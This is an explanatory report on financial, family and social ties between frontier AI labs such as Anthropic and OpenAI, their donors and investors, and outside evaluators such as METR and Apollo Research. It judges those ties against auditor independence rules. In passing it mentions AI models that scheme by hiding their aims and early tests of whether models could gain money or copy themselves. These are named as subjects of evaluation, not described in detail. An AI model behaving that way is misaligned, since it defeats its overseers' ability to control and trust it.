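# Shared donors, investors and social ties between frontier AI developers and their evaluators

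## The organisations involved and what it means for an evaluator to be independent

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Outside organisations called evaluators test those models for dangerous abilities and review what the labs claim about safety. Donors provide much of the money for this testing. Some donors and some of their advisers have also invested in the labs, have sat on their boards, or have relatives who run them.

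One such chain begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2021, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models (Anthropic, 2021). Five years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps Tallinn decide where to give, recommended $775,000 for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, plus $1,426,000 that seems to be a matching pledge. The fund lists Tallinn as the only source. In the same year, according to METR's *Updates*, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published four reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written about its own models and research. Money from an Anthropic investor therefore reaches people whose job includes finding fault with Anthropic. This funding could influence METR's work, but the connection alone is not evidence that it has. The 2021 announcement also does not show how many shares Tallinn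 holds now.

### The labs, their funders and their testers

Three labs come up most often. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. A group of former OpenAI researchers, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI systems reliable and steerable. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm and builds the Gemini models.

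The most prominent grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A grantmaker decides which nonprofits receive a donor's money and need not own that money. Coefficient Giving's main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a group that researches charities, and became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and now works with several major donors. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

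The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", runs application rounds and helps donors choose grants, which the donors then fund. Some of the money passes through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later, often without being publicly named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does publish donors' names, and its 2026 list names both Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors for many grants, including one to the evaluator Apollo Research, with $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz.

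METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who run it. Apollo was a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, measures how fast AI is improving and builds some of the tests that others use. The American and British governments have their own testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute respectively, and the AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders.

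METR's president and Apollo's chief executive both testified to the US Senate in September 2026, and METR gives technical help to the European AI Office under contract. Any bias in an evaluator's findings could therefore affect the law. Critics who suspect this is happening call it regulatory capture, which means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public.

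### A small field and the origin of METR

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, few people thought the problem of losing control of AI was worth funding research on. The harm was in the future, nobody could sell the research, and governments had no office responsible for it. Much of the early money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available.

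The sums were small and the sources overlapped. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn's donations. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. To spend more, it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). A few months later, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that $675,000 had arrived from Tallinn by that route. A researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund could therefore be supported partly by Tallinn's money without having asked him for it. In a pass-through grant like this, money reaches the recipient through an intermediary, so the original donor is not the named funder.

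It's not very surprising that the same donors are also investors. Someone who believed in 2021 that AI would soon become powerful had reason both to pay for safety research and to buy shares in a company that promised to build the technology carefully. Dario Amodei thanked the investors in that first round for supporting Anthropic's mission. The overlap can be explained without a plot, but it could still do harm.

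METR, which came out of this period, began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded ARC as a nonprofit for theoretical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The ARC Evals team did more practical work, giving models such as GPT-4 tools and tasks to see whether they could get money or copy themselves to another computer. According to METR, the plan to leave ARC dates from 19 September 2023, and the team became an independent nonprofit under its new name on 4 December. Between those dates, the team published its case for responsible scaling policies, under which a lab commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

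Money is less scarce now, at least for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, its share of a $38 million project with the research institute RAND. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. They also include pooled funds, which raise the pass-through question again.

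### What auditors mean by independence

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could improperly influence a duty, or could reasonably appear to. The usual terms come from rules for public officials that the OECD (2003), a group of mostly rich countries, first adopted. In its current teaching material, the OECD (2026) calls a conflict actual if the private interest clashes with the duty now, potential if it could do so in a future role or decision, and perceived if a reasonable observer could see a conflict even where none exists. The standards body ISO (2025) applies the same distinction to organisations of every kind, including nonprofits.

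An evaluator's employee who owns Anthropic shares has an actual conflict of interest when grading a Claude model, and a potential one while working only on Google's models. If the employee sold all the shares a month before grading Claude, an outsider might still question their impartiality.

Auditors have dealt with this problem for longer than anyone else in a comparable position. They check a company's statements for outsiders who cannot check them themselves, and the company pays them. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), requires them to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) defines both. Independence in fact, which its code calls independence of mind, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that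 a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This third party need not be an accountant but weighs all the relevant facts, so a hostile headline alone does not show that an auditor lacks independence in appearance.

The SEC gives a practical reason for even an honest auditor to appear independent: investors who doubt an auditor's independence will take little confidence from the audit, however good it is. An older reason seems to me more important, for evaluators as well as auditors, because it does not depend on public relations.

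Cook (1950), a member of the securities commission, told accountants that the most dangerous influences are the ones they do not notice, and that guarding against this unconscious bias was by far the most important purpose of the independence rules.

IESBA groups threats to independence into five types: self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. Most have an obvious counterpart in AI testing. The counterpart to self-review is that METR helped devise the kind of safety policy that labs adopted and now reviews risk assessments that the labs produce. An auditor who finds a threat must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard, or turn down the job. One safeguard is recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of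 Interest* (2025) applies recusal to anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

Under the American SEC rule, an auditor loses independence if the firm, anyone the rule covers on the audit, or their immediate family holds any direct investment in the client. A close relative in an accounting role at the client also ends the auditor's independence, but ordinary fees from the client do not. No law holds AI evaluators to these standards, which fit them imperfectly because auditors earn their income from client fees and the rules were not written with philanthropists in mind.

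### Four ways a tie could change a finding

Evaluators choose which tasks to set, how hard to push a model before concluding that it can't do something, and how to word the result. Those choices can change a finding without anyone lying, so a tie matters if it influences any of them or determines who makes them.

Direct payment is the simplest way a lab could influence an evaluator. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Payment could still influence a result, but only if the lab could take its next contract elsewhere, Apollo wanted that contract, and someone at Apollo softened the work to get it. The ban on outcome-based fees stops a lab from paying for a favourable result, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next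 year. Apollo's change of legal form probably makes this risk more serious, since it now has investors as well as a mission. Apollo partly addresses this by reserving one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders (Apollo Research, 2026).

Lab money can also reach evaluators indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Apollo among 11 recipients of more than $5 million. The Forum is the labs' industry body, and several labs paid into the fund. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies.

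A donor who owns shares in a lab is a less direct threat to an evaluator's independence, because more conditions must hold before the evaluator softens its findings. The donor must still hold a significant stake, a harsh finding must threaten its value, and the donor must care more about that than about the safety work the grant was meant to fund. The evaluator must then learn of the donor's displeasure, or guess at it, and need the money enough to give in. If a foundation holds the shares in its endowment, the invested assets from which it makes its grants, a fall in the lab's value shrinks the grant budget even if nobody's personal wealth changes.

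Evaluators need some donors' money much more than others'. Tallinn's 2026 grant and apparent pledge to METR total $2.2 million, about 3% of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported that August. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million more in October 2026, and a funder on that scale would be much harder to replace.

Audit rules cover some ties to a client's shareholders. A standard from the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, requires an audit firm to be free of any obligation to the client or its owners. The SEC rule bars most loans to an auditor from a shareholder with significant influence over the client. A grant is not a loan, and a small shareholder may have no influence, but the loan rule is still a good reason to ask how much influence any donor has over the lab.

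Personal loyalty can bias an evaluator even when no money is involved. The field is small, so evaluators and lab staff have often worked together, and some are friends or relatives. Such a tie changes a finding if the person who has it takes part in the assessment and goes easier on the lab as a result (perhaps without noticing, as Cook warned), and no colleague or outside reviewer corrects the finding. Recusal keeps that person out of the assessment, but it works less well when the person heads the organisation, because staff may know what their boss would prefer to read.

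The last route is access, where the evaluators are most exposed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on nonpublic information from the companies. METR could not have done that work without their consent. It also receives in-kind (non-cash) support from them in the form of free use of their models for its own research and engineering. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave free model access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

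Under the PCAOB's *ET Section 191*, an auditor who accepts more than a token gift from a client loses independence. Access to a lab's models for testing isn't really a gift in that sense, just as a client's ledgers aren't a gift to its auditor. Free use of the models for general research and engineering looks more like one. Either could alter a finding only if the lab could withdraw it with little harm to itself and the evaluator feared losing it enough to hold something back.

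Published findings will also favour a lab if it refuses access to its harsher critics and keeps admitting milder ones, even if every author is honest. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including its lab relationships and funding, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. There are good reasons for such secrecy, since labs would not share their models otherwise. But the auditors' test relies on an outsider who knows all the relevant facts, and some of those facts may be visible only to METR and the lab.

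## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. Open Philanthropy later funded evaluators, and people close to the grant decision later started Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. No evaluator took part in the grant itself, and Karnofsky had left the board before the team that became METR tested GPT-4.

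OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so the money was a gift, and Open Philanthropy would earn nothing if OpenAI became valuable. Tallinn and Moskovitz, by contrast, stood to profit from their later investments in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy wanted influence, and wrote on the grant page that it expected the main benefits to come from a partnership with OpenAI, "rather than simply from contributing funding" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

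Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was far bigger than its other grants on AI risk. The grant was also large for OpenAI, whose nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI figures that Fortune (2024) reported. If Open Philanthropy paid the grant in full, it supplied roughly a fifth of the total. Musk donated $38 million, his lawyer told the jury in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

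### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the technology and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Open Philanthropy thought such organisations would largely determine whether technical safety research could thrive, and would shape policy if very powerful AI seemed close.

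Open Philanthropy justified the grant's cost as a bet with a fairly small chance of a very large payoff. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, whether or not the grant was a good decision.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI on this. They may never have disagreed as much as OpenAI's early publicity suggested. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, told colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He was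 replying to a critical essay, "Should AI Be Open?", that Open Philanthropy later listed among its sources for the grant.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. These aims are so broad that it would be hard to tell afterwards whether he had achieved them. Open Philanthropy also planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years, in which it would consider, among other questions, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That was a more useful test, but the grant page doesn't report any results from the reviews.

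### How Open Philanthropy made the decision

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, in which OpenAI could spend the money as it saw fit and Karnofsky would get a board seat. On this account, Open Philanthropy suggested the deal, although critics sometimes describe OpenAI as having sold the seat.

Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and other organisations, including safety groups and other labs. A grant investigator handled the case and reviewed the public write-up, which someone else wrote. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, which posted a shorter notice, named the investigator or the person who approved the grant.

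OpenAI staff also read the write-up, the main public account of the decision, before publication. Letting a grantee check for errors and confidential details is reasonable, but readers can't tell what, if anything, changed as a result.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties near the end of the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He later married her and joined her company, Anthropic, in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

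The advisers' jobs seem more important than the shared house, which is the detail people remember. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best-placed labs "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought, and at least two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not specify which advisers it had asked. Amodei and Christiano may have stayed out of it, but Open Philanthropy could easily have said so if they had. It also described no recusal by Karnofsky, who as executive director was presumably senior to whoever investigated the grant.

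An auditor with ties like these could not have claimed independence in appearance, but Open Philanthropy was a funder, and a funder that wants a close partnership has good reason to choose people it knows. It counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the grant's favour because they would make communication easier, and it also disclosed the same friendships as a conflict. Disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI, but to correct any bias from friendship, someone with no ties to OpenAI would have had to make the decision or at least check it.

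### What Karnofsky did on the board

Outsiders know very little about this. The most specific evidence is an email from September 2017, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. (The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.)

That summer OpenAI's founders had discussed turning it into a for-profit company, but the talks broke down over how much control Musk would have. On 22 September Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, sent Musk a summary of a conversation with Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and might give a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identifies "Holden" as Karnofsky, almost certainly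 correctly.

If the summary is accurate, Karnofsky used the prospect of more money to push for a nonprofit OpenAI, which is the kind of influence the grant was supposed to buy. But Zilis was passing on what Altman had told her about Karnofsky, and Altman had a reason to make the nonprofit's finances sound promising because he wanted to keep it. The other founders had also just told Zilis that they wanted to stay with the nonprofit, after falling out with Musk over control, so OpenAI might have stayed a nonprofit that year without any pressure from Karnofsky.

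In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a company whose investors could earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money in the first round. The nonprofit's board kept control, and a draft of the announcement lists Karnofsky as a director. It isn't public whether he supported the change, opposed it or bargained over its terms. Some of the terms look like what a safety-minded director would have wanted. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only those without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Nothing in the record credits Karnofsky with these rules. They may also have left it unclear whether he counted as having a stake himself, because employees could receive stakes and his partner, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The draft set no rule for a stake held by a director's partner.

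In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They failed, according to three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was a director at the time. If either Amodei was in that group, Karnofsky was being asked to judge a complaint from his own family. It is not known how he responded or whether he recused himself.

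### Why Karnofsky left and who followed

Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. The date is approximate because OpenAI issued no press release. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber estimated the date from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website, which dropped Karnofsky's name between October and November.

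The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020, according to Mathews and Goldman, so Karnofsky probably stayed on the board for much of a year afterward. A lab's directors can see plans and finances that a rival would like to know. There is no evidence that Karnofsky passed anything on, but recusal could not have resolved the conflict of interest for long, since almost any important decision at OpenAI would also affect a direct competitor.

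On 8 September 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining the board. Toner worked on strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner*, Open Philanthropy's founding grant to the Georgetown centre was $55 million over five years. The article also says that Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him. Loeber guessed that Karnofsky had picked her, partly because the seat appeared to be permanent.

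That last point is doubtful. A reader of Loeber's timeline objected that the deal covered only three years and so would have run out in 2020. Karnofsky seemed to agree when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Open Philanthropy had got a seat "for a few years". The grant page lists a three-year term for the money but no term for the seat. Karnofsky could recommend a successor, but Open Philanthropy probably had no right to choose one or to keep her on the board.

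In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. He soon returned, and Toner, one of the four directors who had remained, resigned (Hetzner, 2024). The day after the dismissal, Loeber wrote that people linked to Open Philanthropy had too much power on the board. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both advised a research centre funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, so Loeber doubted that their votes were independent. He also saw a hint of a corporate conflict in Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic, though he did not accuse anyone of acting on it. Many critics who worry about AI risk complain instead that Open Philanthropy paid for influence and then lost it.

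### Did the grant do more good than harm?

These critics argue that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development, leaving the world less time to prepare. They also argue that the grant lent OpenAI credibility, since a funder known for taking AI risk seriously had publicly described its leaders as "highly value-aligned". Open Philanthropy got a temporary board seat in exchange, and by the end of 2023 neither Karnofsky nor his successor was on the board.

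On the podcast, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force, and argued that much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Other defenders add that OpenAI would have existed anyway. They think that without the grant it would have run short of money and turned to investors sooner.

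OpenAI was founded in December 2015, more than a year before the grant, so Open Philanthropy did not create it. It is harder to judge how much the money sped up OpenAI's progress. OpenAI later wrote that in early 2017 it realised it would need billions of dollars for computing, and the $30 million grant is a tiny part of that. But OpenAI was operating on a much smaller scale at the time. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand its cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and estimated that this would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. One year's payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of that total. Two months later Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, which probably made the money Open Philanthropy had already promised more valuable.

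It seems that other donors could not easily have replaced the $30 million grant. Musk had wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment at its launch, but the nonprofit raised only about $135 million. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. The stronger interest in investing supports the defenders' guess that OpenAI would have become a for-profit sooner without the grant. The grant probably helped OpenAI grow in those two years, and it may also have delayed the point at which investors had a claim on OpenAI.

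The influence that Open Philanthropy paid for is much harder to trace. Some defenders have claimed that the seat led to good changes that confidentiality prevents them from describing. That could be true, but outsiders cannot check it without board minutes or testimony from the directors of the time. Toner's testimony gives some reason to doubt how much any outside director could do. She told the court in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that managers had routinely left directors uninformed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Karnofsky served earlier, when OpenAI was smaller, and may have been better informed if he visited every week as planned.

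In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Christiano, one of the two advisers in the 2017 disclosure, to its board. He had by then also worked at CAISI. He sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

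## Family and social ties, and how grantmakers handle them

Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei, the housemates in the 2017 disclosure, all later took roles at Anthropic or connected to it. Amodei runs the company. Christiano became one of the first trustees of a body that helps choose its board. Karnofsky advised METR while his wife was Anthropic's president, and then joined the company himself.

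Dates matter in judging these ties. A marriage can influence a decision only if it exists at the time, but it is harder to tell when a job starts to have an influence, because people can want a job long before they are hired.

### Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic

Daniela Amodei had a part in Open Philanthropy's history before the organisation existed. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, in which Karnofsky explained his departure from Open Philanthropy, includes a message from Moskovitz. He thanked Amodei for "luring [Karnofsky] to San Francisco" about 14 years earlier for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

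Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, until 2024, by the end as its Director of AI Strategy. Anthropic started in 2021, so for about three years he held a senior position at the funder while married to Anthropic's president. Many of the AI grants that Open Philanthropy made in that period went to people with no role in evaluating Anthropic.

His work for METR is more directly relevant. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. An earlier version listed him as a current adviser and as Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy. METR took its present name in December 2023, so he probably held both roles for at least a few months around then.

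The disclosure is better than most in this field because it covers the money as well as the marriage. It leaves out when the arrangement ended and which questions he advised on, so a reader can't tell whether he had any say in METR's work on Claude. Whether he did would matter under the auditors' rule on family shareholdings, which might still allow an adviser who does no work on the audit.

By then, Karnofsky was working mainly on responsible scaling policies. He wrote in 2024 that he had spent more than a year helping to design and promote such a framework, under which a lab would pause if its protections were not ready in time. He planned to continue this work at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute.

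In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where he worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile. The company said he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to Karnofsky's wife or brother-in-law.

Karnofsky had spent years on these policies and was an obvious person for Anthropic to hire. But METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and some of its staff may be judging the work of someone who used to advise them. Auditors would call this a familiarity threat. It did not exist while he was at Open Philanthropy, so no disclosure made at the time of a grant could have covered it.

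The financial interest has also grown. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $60 billion when Karnofsky joined and $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, lists Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board.

### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

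Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to stop the company from putting shareholders' returns ahead of its public mission. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect some of the company's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026. The trust does not test models, but the directors it elects can influence how much access Anthropic gives to evaluators and what the company does with their findings.

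Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names the first five trustees:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who runs the health charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruism projects

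All five had some connection to Open Philanthropy. Robinson had been its chief of staff and Christiano one of its technical advisers. Matheny had founded the Georgetown centre with its funding. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. Bahl's charity had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

These connections vary widely in strength. Bahl's and Shah's came from global health, where nobody had any reason to care about Anthropic. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic overlap through Karnofsky's marriage and through Moskovitz, who put money into both, but a link to Open Philanthropy is not in itself a link to Anthropic. Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of investors. That is true in that they hold no shares, but one investor's foundation had paid for much of the work that made some of them suitable candidates.

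Christiano's appointment is the most directly relevant to evaluation. METR's team was part of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, for most of 2023, so for some of that year he was probably a trustee of a lab that his organisation's evaluators might test. He had no financial stake in Anthropic, but he was a former colleague and housemate of its chief executive. Anthropic's board had chosen the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews.

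Christiano was among the best-known researchers on the problem the trust was set up to watch, and most people who understood it in 2023 had worked with the Amodeis, so I don't think his appointment shows that the board wanted a compliant trustee. Anthropic promises "financially disinterested" trustees, which is a weak definition of independence because a friend of the founders can meet it.

By late October 2026, only Shah remained of the original five trustees. In January the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Bahl and Robinson had left, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Robinson was by then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and so had been leading a central organisation of the movement while helping to choose a lab's directors. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, according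 to Anthropic (2026). The other trustees in late October were the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, and one seat was vacant.

The new trustees have fewer obvious ties to effective altruism, but Kahn reported that one of them, Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had spent about seven months on the trust, which is supposed to check the company. Nobody has published when the job talks began. If they began while he was still a trustee, he was helping to oversee people who were deciding whether to hire him. A rule against owning shares doesn't address that conflict, but a waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would.

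Cuéllar also had an earlier link to the Amodei family through Karnofsky, who worked at the Carnegie Endowment while Cuéllar was its president. The link may have played no part in his appointment, since he had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models and was an obvious candidate without it. Still, it shows how closely connected people in this field are, even when the trust recruits outside effective altruism.

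Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company's influence over these choices is hard to judge because the agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops described the structure in October. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might limit whom the trust can appoint to the board, was not public either.

### From grantmaker to evaluator or lab

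Ajeya Cotra moved from a funder to an evaluator. She led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped with strategy for its AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. She now works at METR on threat modelling and assessing the risk of losing control of AI. While still a grantmaker, she ran a $25 million programme to fund benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*. That work is very close to METR's.

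She helped decide which tests deserved funding and now works for METR, which makes such tests. Her grantmaking came before her job there, so she was not approving money for her own employer. If she already hoped to work at an organisation she was assessing, that could have affected her decisions, but there is no evidence of this. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, although its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds. Her move creates no direct tie to a lab.

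One of Cotra's earlier roles did overlap with her grantmaking. According to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*, she sat on the board of Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical research of that kind. These roles can conflict, because a director owes loyalty to an organisation that a grantmaker has to be ready to turn down. Funders often put staff on grantees' boards to monitor how grants are spent, so this was not unusual, but someone else would have needed to make or check any decision about Redwood.

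Joe Carlsmith joined the funder Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and came to lead the team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that his last day there was 31 October and that he would start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character.

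Carlsmith's case is a weaker example of conflict than Karnofsky's because his research did not involve assessing particular labs or approving grants to evaluators. But his team's conclusions helped determine how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk, and that money supported the evaluators. The team concluded that AI could be catastrophic, which would be an unlikely way to please a future employer that builds it, although Anthropic's founders say much the same. The team also published its reasoning at length so that people who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could check it, a safeguard that private grant decisions lack.

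If such moves are common, the worry is more about what everyone in the field expects than about any one person. A grantmaker who thinks their best next job is at Anthropic has some reason to avoid making enemies there. Two examples, Karnofsky and Carlsmith, are too few to establish a pattern.

### A shared office in Berkeley

Evaluators and lab researchers also meet at work. METR's 2024 job advert *Head of Operations* offered lunch, dinner and snacks at a coworking space in downtown Berkeley that METR shared with other AI safety organisations. The description fits Constellation, a nonprofit whose workspace takes up four floors of an office building there, according to its job advert *Site Operations Lead*.

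According to Constellation's *Operations Generalist*, more than 100 people from dozens of nonprofit, university, industry and government organisations use its space each week. Dozens of people from its past programmes have gone on to safety jobs at organisations including METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Constellation also runs weekly seminars and quotes a member of Anthropic's technical staff in its publicity.

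Constellation presents trust built through long contact as one of the benefits, and it is probably right. An evaluator who knows a lab's researchers can find out quickly whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test, and may hear about problems that nobody would put in an email. But auditors call this kind of trust familiarity, and an evaluator will find it harder to write that a company's safety case is inadequate aftereating lunch near the person who wrote it.

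Auditors have the same difficulty, since they often spend weeks in a client's offices. Audit firms deal with it partly by rotating the partners in charge, which a small evaluator can hardly do. How serious the problem was at METR depends on facts that are not public, mainly whether the people testing a lab's models shared the space with that lab's staff during the test. Sharing a building with Anthropic researchers is a much weaker tie than being married to one, and I would give it little weight without evidence of such overlap.

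### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

In its early years, Open Philanthropy published its staff's relationships with grantees in its grant write-ups, as it did for OpenAI in March 2017. It ended this practice in August 2017. Since then, grant investigators have disclosed relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant.

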